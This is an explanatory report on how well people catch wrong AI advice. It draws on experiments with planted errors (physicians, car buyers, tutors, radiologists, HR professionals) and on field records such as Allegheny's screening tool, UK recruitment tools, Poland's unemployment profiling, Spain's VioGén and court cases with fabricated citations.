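### How the experiments work

Researchers start with cases whose correct answers they know. They pair each case with real or simulated AI advice and choose what share of the advice will be wrong. If every participant sees both correct and wrong advice, researchers can calculate d, the share of wrong advice that people override, and f, the share of correct advice that they override. Some experiments instead compare a group that gets only correct advice with one that gets some wrong advice. This shows how much the wrong advice worsens people's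 decisions, but it doesn't give d or f directly.

In a task with two possible answers, someone who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would catch 50% of the AI's errors but would also reject 50% of its correct advice.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it before making up their own minds. Many systems show the advice together with the case, and an experiment that does the same doesn't show what each participant would have decided alone.

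### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

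Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside conventional medical sources, but did not have to. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning, including the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

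| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Cases with the right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from the researchers' statistical model, so they do not match a simple subtraction. The trial was small, but its protocol and analysis plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated more than three weeks before the trial began, which makes it less likely that the researchers chose their analysis to suit the results.

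Averages over all six cases understate the effect of the flawed advice, which appeared in only three. If the physicians who received it did as well as the control group on the three unaltered cases, they must have reached the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones, about 29 percentage points less often than the control group. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

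All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It cannot show that training has no effect, because untrained doctors might have done even worse. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would have needed untrained physicians in both groups as well.

The trial also had no group without AI, which makes the 14 points harder to interpret. Suppose doctors would score 75% unaided and 85% with correct advice. A group that used the three correct recommendations and ignored all the wrong ones would average 80%. It would score five points less than the control group because it received fewer correct recommendations, even though the wrong ones had not misled it. Some of the difference in the trial may therefore reflect less correct advice rather than automation bias.

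### The reply to the trial

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, and that the aim should be calibrated trust in AI, not general suspicion of it.

Their point about sources is a fair criticism of the trial, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Participants trusted AI advice more than advice from other people, but the supposed source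 made no difference to their performance.

Wrong treatment harms a patient equally whether the mistake came from an AI or a textbook, but the source affects how best to prevent such mistakes. If doctors are vulnerable to any confident and plausible suggestion, practice in testing a diagnosis against the evidence may help them more than another lesson on language models.

The argument for calibrated trust is stronger than the argument for distrusting all AI advice. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in one group's advice and gave the other group only correct advice, so the comparison measures the harm from wrong advice but not the harm from rejecting good advice. A control-group doctor who distrusted everything would have rejected six correct recommendations. Researchers have since tested prompts that encourage doctors to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

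### Unnecessary overrides of advice on used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how damaging unnecessary overrides can be. Its 240 participants were adults in Germany or Austria with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the prices in 16 car listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice on every listing, and three car experts had independently established the right answers. The researchers selected the listings so that the AI was right in 75% of cases.

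Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions. In 9.7% of all decisions they rejected wrong advice, and in 20.8% they rejected correct advice. Since 25% of the advice was wrong, d was 9.7 / 25, or 39%, and f was 20.8 / 75, or 28%. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always produced a right answer and rejecting correct advice always produced a wrong one. Their accuracy was therefore

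75% − 20.8% + 9.7% = 63.9%

Someone who accepted all the advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%. At this error rate, human review helps only if d is more than three times f, but d was only 1.4 times f.

The researchers also tested whether a more informative display would help. One group of 60 participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or both.

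| What participants saw | d | f | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 44% | 32% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict and explanation | 40% | 28% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 36% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all with explanations | 35% | 23% | 66.9% |

Participants were five points more accurate with the richest display than with the simplest, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. An employer who looked only at accuracy would choose the richest display and miss that reviewers using it caught fewer of the AI's errors.

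The drop in d across the four groups could be due to chance. But when the researchers pooled the groups, showing the separate verdicts significantly reduced the share of errors that participants caught, from 41.9% to 35.8%. The reduction came from listings where the two verdicts agreed, for which the share fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had made sure that the AI was wrong just as often when the verdicts agreed as when they disagreed. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change how often participants overrode the AI.

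Taking agreement as a good sign can be reasonable, because in many real systems it does make an error less likely. Here the researchers had removed that connection and gave participants no feedback that could have revealed this. The display also described how the AI had reached its verdict but added no new facts about the car. A reviewer judging whether a price is fair may learn more from the prices of three similar cars than from a paragraph defending the AI's answer.

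The participants received a fixed fee however well they did, so they had little reason to work hard. Employees with more to lose might do better. Still, the result is not unusual. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

### Domain expertise

People who know a subject should be better at noticing wrong advice about it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online panel. Both groups read praise that tutors had given to students and judged whether it was effective, for example because it recognised the student's effort. GPT-4 also judged the praise and was right in 80% of the cases they saw.

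When participants saw only the AI's verdict, tutors caught 34% of its errors and lay participants caught 25%. But tutors also rejected 21% of its correct verdicts, compared with 13% for lay participants. Because correct verdicts were four times as common as wrong ones, tutors were slightly less accurate overall (70.3% against 74.2%). That difference could be due to chance, although it was significant when the researchers averaged all the versions of the task.

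This was a weak test of expertise. Without AI, tutors got 69.6% of cases right and lay participants 71.4%, so the tutors had no measurable advantage. The tutors were also young, averaging 22, and both groups had just completed a short lesson on effective praise. The tutors' training seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at judging the praise.

Chen and colleagues also found that, without AI, tutors were right in 48% of the cases that the AI got wrong and lay participants in 46%, compared with at least 75% of the other cases for both groups. The AI and the participants therefore tended to struggle with the same cases, which limits how many errors any reviewer could correct. Seeing the wrong advice reduced accuracy on these cases by 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay participants.

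Experience made a larger difference among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

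When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced readers gave the right rating about equally often (79.7% and 82.3% of the time). When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were right 45.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers (19.8%), but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases.

The table compares these groups with the participants in the other two experiments. For the radiologists, d counts only the wrong suggestions they replaced with the right rating, and f counts the correct suggestions they replaced with a wrong one.

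| Participants | Advice that was wrong | d | f | d / f | d / f needed to break even | AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car buyers | 25% | 39% | 28% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 75% | 64% |
| Tutors | 20% | 34% | 21% | 1.7 | 4.0 | 80% | 70% |
| Lay judges of tutoring | 20% | 25% | 13% | 1.8 | 4.0 | 80% | 74% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 70% | 62% |
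| Moderately experienced radiologists | 30% | 25% | 19% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 70% | 64% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 70% | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists were at least as accurate as the simulated AI, and their lead of about one point is too small to mean much in a study with 27 readers. The AI was also easier to beat because it was wrong in almost a third of cases. With the same d and f, these radiologists would have reduced the accuracy of a system that was right 80% of the time.

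Less experienced staff also have the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for finding collapsed lungs, points out that correct alerts help junior doctors most and that wrong ones can harm them most. So if an employer gives AI to its newest staff because they need it most, its users will be the people least able to catch its errors.

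The expertise that helps people override wrong AI advice is probably the ability to reach the right answer independently. The radiologists gained more of this ability through years of practice, but the tutors' training apparently did not improve theirs. A job title or certificate is a poor substitute for checking whether someone outperforms the system on cases that are difficult for the system.

### Professionals overseeing discriminatory recommendations

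An AI system can also give advice that is usually sensible but consistently unfair to some groups. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on how professionals respond to such a system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

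The applicants were real people. Job applicants had already added up numbers, and loan applicants had already decided how much of the money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well in these tasks. Some professionals had no AI. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that took both into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

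Despite this warning, they followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those using the fair AI showed no such bias, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women. Neither system removed discrimination by nationality.

Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI's small influence on each choice still reversed the direction of gender discrimination across the group.

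The experiment gives no value for d or f because the researchers did not classify individual recommendations as errors. When the generic AI recommended a man over a woman, the man might have been better at the task. The discrimination is visible only across many decisions, so a reviewer who examines one pair of applicants at a time may have nothing to object to. To catch it, an organisation has to compare outcomes for different groups rather than rely on the person approving each case.

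These professionals knew where the system was likely to go wrong, but they had reasons not to act on that knowledge. The experiment paid them for their applicants' performance, not for fairness, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%). In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had some of the epistemic access that oversight requires but lacked fitting intentions.

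Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends setting clear guidelines and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test either remedy.

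### Rare errors

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than an employer would normally tolerate. Researchers need many errors to measure d, but people may behave differently when errors are rare.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) varied the accuracy of a simulated AI from 50% to 95%. Participants searched cloudy images for a perfect letter T among similar shapes, and the AI drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. Participants became less likely to notice the AI's errors when its accuracy was very high.

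They also found that some errors were much harder to catch than others. When the AI drew a box around the wrong shape, participants could look inside the box and see the mistake. When it overlooked a T, nothing showed them where to look, and they did much worse. The same probably applies in an office. When a fraud system flags an innocent customer, the investigator has a case to examine, but a fraud it misses stays among thousands of cases that nobody has a reason to open.

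Part of the explanation is what psychologists call the prevalence effect, which has little to do with AI. People who search for something rare, such as abnormal blood cells in a sample, become more inclined to answer that it is not there, so they miss more of the cases where it is. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that adding more people may not solve the problem, because people who see the same rare events under similar conditions tend to make the same mistakes. A second reviewer may therefore catch fewer of the first one's errors than a manager would expect.

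Experience with a system affects people's trust in it as well. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 participants an AI diagram generator that was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Participants who saw more errors used it less. In an earlier face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants who had just completed a round with only correct advice relied on the AI more, and then made more errors when it was wrong.

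Telling people how accurate an AI is can change how much its wrong advice misleads them. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 94 people matched faces using an AI that was right about 93% of the time. Each participant was told that the AI was 95% accurate in one part of the task and 70% accurate in another, although the system was the same throughout. When people believed the AI was 95% accurate, their odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about a seventh as high with wrong advice as with correct advice. When they believed it was 70% accurate, the odds were about a quarter as high. A vendor that advertises a high accuracy rate may therefore make its customers' staff less likely to catch the remaining errors.

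A more accurate system can still leave fewer errors uncorrected, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose one system is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, while another is wrong in 10 and reviewers catch a fifth. Reviewers would miss 50 errors from the first system and 8 from the second. But they would be less likely to catch an error for any person affected by one from the second system, and an employer who assumed they would still catch half would underestimate how many errors remain.

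### From vignettes to real work

Participants in a vignette experiment know only what the vignette contains about the case. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, examine the patient or order a test, and may discover that the advice was wrong. Allegheny's hotline workers could similarly draw on the call and the family's records. Vignette experiments may therefore underestimate how well people override wrong advice at work.

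Planted errors also differ from the ones a real model makes. Matzen and colleagues simulated their AI because the cases a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right, which would have confounded the comparison. But reviewers at work have to deal with the cases a real model gets wrong. In the tutoring experiment, which used GPT-4's own verdicts, even without advice people struggled with many of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong. A careful doctor may find a false diagnosis that a researcher inserted into a straightforward case easier to catch than a mistake the model would make by itself.

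It is hard to say whether participants try harder than employees. They know they are being studied, and the instructions may warn them that the AI will sometimes be wrong, as the letter-search instructions did twice. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each patient, and no other patients were waiting. But a wrong diagnosis would not harm a real patient, and participants who judged tutoring with only the AI's verdict spent about six or seven seconds on each case.

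The experiments are also short. The median session in the used-car experiment lasted 17 minutes. A claims handler who has used the same system for a year may have learned which claims it misjudges, or may have stopped reading its recommendations because they have nearly always been right. Such a short session cannot show which will happen.

Vignettes also cannot show what happens after a decision, because the trial ends when the participant writes down an answer. In a hospital, a colleague or a laboratory result may reveal a wrong diagnosis before it harms the patient, and in an office a supervisor may block a correct override.

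## Records from AI systems in use

Records from AI systems in use are much less artificial than experiments. But they seldom show how many errors staff missed, because an employer usually doesn't know which outputs were wrong.

### How to read an override rate

Suppose a log shows that staff override 5% of a system's outputs. They may have read every case carefully and agreed with a good system, or they may have approved almost everything without reading it. The override rate, r, combines the detection rate with the false override rate:

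r = e × d + (1 − e) × f

As before, e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. In each row of the table, staff override 50 of 1,000 outputs, and overriding a wrong output always corrects it.

| What staff do | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | d | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Miss most errors and spoil good outputs | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 80 |
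| Catch only the obvious errors of a poor system | 200 | 50 | 0 | 25% | 150 |
| Reject one output in 20 at random | 100 | 5 | 45 | 5% | 140 |

The logged override rate would be the same in all four cases, even though one team removes every error and two end up with more errors than the system made.

Even if every override were justified, the detection rate d could not exceed r / e, the override rate divided by the system's error rate. Staff who override 1% of outputs from a system that is wrong 10% of the time catch at most a tenth of its errors. A very low override rate is therefore alarming if other evidence shows that the system is often wrong, but it means little without such evidence.

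An overall override rate can also hide differences between groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

Finding d requires knowing which outputs were wrong. An organisation can plant errors or study a fault discovered later. Successful appeals are a poorer guide because they cover only decisions that people knew about and chose to contest. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland, some of which human error had made too harsh or too lenient. Judges tended to discount the recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences, a difference that a single detection rate would have hidden.

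### Recruiters who rarely read the low scores

More than 30 employers voluntarily gave evidence about automated recruitment to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought that their tools only supported decisions. *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published in March 2026, concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions.

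Employers mostly used the AI tools early in hiring, before anyone had met the candidates. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the tools scored CVs, written answers, psychometric tests and video interviews. Employers told the ICO that hiring managers then looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose who went through to the next stage. The employers regarded this review as meaningful human involvement, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates who had scored poorly.

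In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager was told in training to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, weighs them against other information such as CVs, and then decides.

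The manager in the case study had the authority and information to override the tool, and had learned that every score needed a review. It isn't clear whether the manager knew where the tool tended to go wrong. Knowing this might have helped the manager choose which red candidates to read, but it could not have helped with answers the manager never opened.

Managers who read only the high scorers' answers are also much more likely to miss some errors than others. If the tool rates an unsuitable candidate green, the manager will probably notice on reading the answers or at the interview. If it rates a suitable candidate red, the manager never reads the answers and has no chance to notice. Suppose the tool rates 200 of 1,000 applicants green and 500 red. A manager who turns down 60 of the green candidates has overridden 30% of the tool's favourable ratings and looks like an active, independent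 reviewer. But if the same manager rejects all 500 red candidates without reading their answers, he or she catches none of the tool's mistakes among them.

Employers would have trouble noticing if a hiring tool rejected many good applicants. They told the ICO that automation had shortened hiring times, improved the performance of candidates in the final stages and helped them keep staff, but all of that could be true even if the tool did so. Regular bias reviews might reveal part of the problem, but only a few of the employers carried them out.

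Some hiring processes give recruiters no chance to override a rejection. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the ICO warns applicants that an employer may reject anyone below a set score before a recruiter can look at the application. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

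The number of applications helps to explain why. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each would need more than 830 hours, or about 22 working weeks. The company believes its assessment lets recruiters fairly judge candidates who lack relevant experience, but the ICO notes that developers design such tools to reduce human labour. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on these rules, expects that many employers with large volumes of applications will have to accept that their decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards.

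The ICO's findings come from conversations and documents, not an audit. The ICO doesn't say how many of the employers were making solely automated decisions, and it didn't examine outcomes, so there is no detection rate. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than average, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The findings are good evidence that a manager's signature on a decision does not show that the manager considered it.

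### Child welfare workers who departed from wrong scores

The call workers in Allegheny County are a more encouraging example. Because of the database fault, theirs is also one of the few cases in which researchers know which outputs were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed nearly 12,000 calls from before and after the tool's launch, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

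The workers did take the tool into account. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the calls that it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards, they screened in 71% of the calls that should have had that label, while the share of all calls they screened in stayed at around 45%. They investigated about as many families as before, but chose different ones, in closer agreement with the model.

Yet workers could depart from a badly wrong score. Among calls that should have had a mandatory label, they screened in roughly the same proportion whatever score they saw, even when the part of the score that triggers the label was more than 12 points too low. They were less successful with inflated scores. They screened out more of the calls mistakenly labelled mandatory, but there was no equally clear sign that they corrected inflated scores lower on the scale.

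The workers may have overridden wrong scores without realising that they were wrong. They could already recognise many high-risk calls before the tool existed, as the 58% shows, and they may have kept forming their own view and giving the score only some weight. A child in danger benefits whether or not the worker notices the error, but a worker who doesn't notice it won't report a fault to the agency. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that they didn't discover it. The system therefore went on producing wrong scores while staff corrected many individual cases.

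The workers had access to the original records and experience of deciding without a score. It probably also helped that they had time to inspect the records and that the county did not expect them to follow the score every time, because the score estimated only one of several things that mattered.

The study looked back at decisions already made, so it cannot show which of these was most important. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think that showing workers more of the tool's inputs might not have helped. A convenient summary of a family's history might have made the fault obvious or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

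### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Staff in Poland's employment services changed only 0.58% of the profiles that their system assigned, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018). Some managers had forbidden overrides. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one profile, so the option was known and it worked.

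The system scored each person on 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. About a third of unemployed people went into the lowest of its three groups for "employment potential", and most offices had almost nothing to offer them.

If just 5% of the profiles were wrong, an override rate of 0.58% means that counsellors openly corrected at most 12% of the errors. Nobody appears to have measured the true error rate, which would be hard to do for a category as vague as employment potential. But there were good reasons to doubt the profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the country's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the group that received little help.

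Automation bias is a poor explanation for the low override rate, because many staff had little faith in the system. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system needed to change. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that front-line staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

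Their earlier article shows how this could happen. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and the counsellor had to choose from 22 answers. The list did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although both came up repeatedly. Some counsellors ticked the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition". Others asked further questions until they found a problem that was on the list. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group, whatever the score.

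These counsellors knew where the system fell short. They acted on that knowledge before the system produced a profile, so the log recorded no override. The 0.58% therefore understates how much people influenced the results. But a workaround is a bad substitute for an override. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no formal way to appeal against the profile. The ministry would also not learn from its records that the list of answers was incomplete.

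Some of the recorded overrides may not have corrected errors. The ministry's training materials told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's attitude seemed inconsistent with their answers. The override was therefore partly a defence against dishonest claimants, and a counsellor who misjudged someone's attitude could have replaced a correct profile with a wrong one.

In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system could use. The government stopped using it in 2019.

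### Spain's VioGén system

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers enter her answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) states that officers leave the risk level unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas, which audits algorithms, sees this as a sign that officers treat the risk level as more than a recommendation and defer to it over their own judgement.

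Officers may well defer too readily to VioGén, but the fact that they leave 95% of its scores unaltered doesn't show it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers can raise the score by hand if they think the risk is higher. If that is the only change they can make, they will leave alone every score that is correct or too high. If the software underestimated the risk for 4% of women, officers who corrected all of those scores and no others would leave 96% unaltered. If it underestimated the risk for 20%, officers who altered 5% of the scores would have caught at most a quarter of the underestimates.

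Nobody outside the government can easily find out which of these is closer to the truth. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. Eticas had no access to the code or the data, and it notes that people who helped develop VioGén did most of the studies of the system.

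The 95% figure is also old, from a study published in 2014. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025. Police appear to still use the system, but the figure may not apply to the revised version.

Officers in Spain and counsellors in Poland also enter most of the answers the score depends on. Because they have already influenced the inputs, they have less reason to change the result, so a low override rate is less surprising than it would be for a tool that uses data the reviewer has never seen. They are also a weaker check on the score, because an officer who misunderstands a victim's answer will enter it wrongly and may then find the resulting score reasonable.

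### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

Lawyers have more authority over their work than most reviewers, and they can look up a case to check whether it exists. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two sets of court documents that cited fabricated cases.

In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI tools whose limits he apparently did not know, and had believed the results were genuine. His solicitor used the research without checking it. The solicitor's failure was different, because he had a professional duty to verify the citations whatever their source. He could probably have looked them all up in an hour or two, and he had the authority to remove the false ones.

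The reason for the failure is less clear in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, in which a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. She denied using AI to produce them, but the judges concluded that she had either done so or deliberately included false citations. If she did use AI, she might not have known that it could invent cases, or she might have known and not checked. The court also raised questions about the people responsible for supervising her and giving her work, which suggests that more than one check had failed.

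Legal regulators had already published guidance on the risks of AI, but the judges said that guidance alone was not enough. These cases support the judges' view, since the solicitor did not make an ordinary check that would have caught the errors even if he had known nothing about AI.

Cases like these cannot show how often lawyers catch fabricated citations. They come to light because an opponent or a judge looks for a cited case and cannot find it. A lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no public record of the override.

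### Time, workload and having to justify an override

The table compares the working conditions of three groups of reviewers. The override figures are not directly comparable because only the Allegheny figure refers to outputs known to be wrong.

| | Allegheny call workers | Hiring manager in the ICO's case study | Polish counsellors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the score | The call and the county's records | Each candidate's answers | An interview |
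| Time per case | Enough to inspect the records | A glance at red candidates | About five minutes |
| Formal obstacle to overriding | A supervisor's approval, for mandatory labels only | None mentioned | A written justification, visible to the ministry |
| Overrides | 43% of mistaken mandatory labels | Apparently none for red candidates | 0.58% of all profiles |

All three groups had some information of their own to weigh against the score. They differed more in whether they had time to use it and in what they stood to lose by overriding the score.

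When profiling began in Poland in 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, according to ministry statistics, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. The following year, 69% of interviews lasted no more than four minutes. Researchers who visited one understaffed office found that it was profiling 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, or about seven to eight hours of interviews. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that some counsellors never asked all the questions.

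Overriding the software took extra time because the counsellor had to type a justification. If that took five minutes, it would have roughly doubled the length of an average case. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

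Less direct evidence from elsewhere also suggests that staff rely more on AI when their workload is heavy. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks appeared to increase over-reliance. Eticas refers to a suggestion that Spanish police become less willing to question VioGén when their workload increases. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. None of these sources compares the detection rates of busy and less busy staff who use the same system, so the size of the effect is unknown.

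Having to justify decisions can make people more or less willing to override an algorithm, as Sterz and colleagues suggested. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who were accountable to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. What happened in Poland seems to conflict with this, but the Polish rule required justification only for departures from the algorithm. A counsellor who changed a profile had to explain why in writing to readers who included the ministry, but she did not have to explain accepting a profile, even a wrong one. When she was unsure, her safest course was therefore to agree with the computer. If she also had to give reasons for a sample of the profiles she accepted, agreeing would no longer reliably spare her from having to explain.

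Allegheny's rule was one-sided too, yet workers still dropped about a third of the calls with a mandatory label. One possible reason is that they could take their case to a supervisor in the same agency, who could consider the details of the call, whereas staff in Poland had to make a written entry in a national database. The county also applied its rule only to the highest scores, where wrongly dropping a call could do the most harm, while Poland required a justification for every change.

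Staff may have other reasons not to override. Polish counsellors saw people in the lowest group as rarely as twice a year, and those in the middle group up to once a week. One counsellor said it was "a big plus" not to have to take care of people in the lowest group. Moving someone up to the middle group would have given an overworked counsellor more to do, and the person who would have benefited often didn't know which group he was in. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the workload may have weakened counsellors' intention to correct wrong placements.

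Practice also varied within Poland, although every office used the same software under the same law. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively made the final decision, while in others its result was only part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their circumstances. It identifies four kinds of influence on how well front-line staff oversee an algorithm: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Two counsellors who knew the system's faults equally well could therefore override it at quite different rates if they worked in different offices.

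## Trials of training and decision aids

Training might help staff who are free to override an AI system choose the right outputs to override, though it can't shorten a counsellor's queue or lift a manager's ban on overrides. Researchers test this by giving some people a lesson, a warning or an on-screen aid and comparing their decisions with those of people who went without.

A good result is a rise in the detection rate, d, with little or no rise in the false override rate, f. Mere suspicion raises both. If training changes the rates by Δd and Δf for a system with error rate e, and every justified override corrects the error, it reduces errors only if

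e × Δd > (1 − e) × Δf

When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a course that raises d by 18 points does more harm than good if it also raises f by more than 2 points.

### General lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested the simplest form of training, a page to read, on 36 pupils in their last year at Estonian high schools. A randomly chosen 19 spent a little over four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction, which took less than a minute. All of them then worked through eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT that they could use or reject, and four of the eight answers were wrong.

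Pupils who had read the full text rejected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 44% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. If people reacted the same way to a system that is wrong 5% of the time, then for every 1,000 outputs the lesson would lead them to reject about 4 more wrong ones and about 170 more correct ones.

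Even justified rejections did little good, because the puzzles were hard for the pupils too. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong answers but found the right one in only 22 of those cases.

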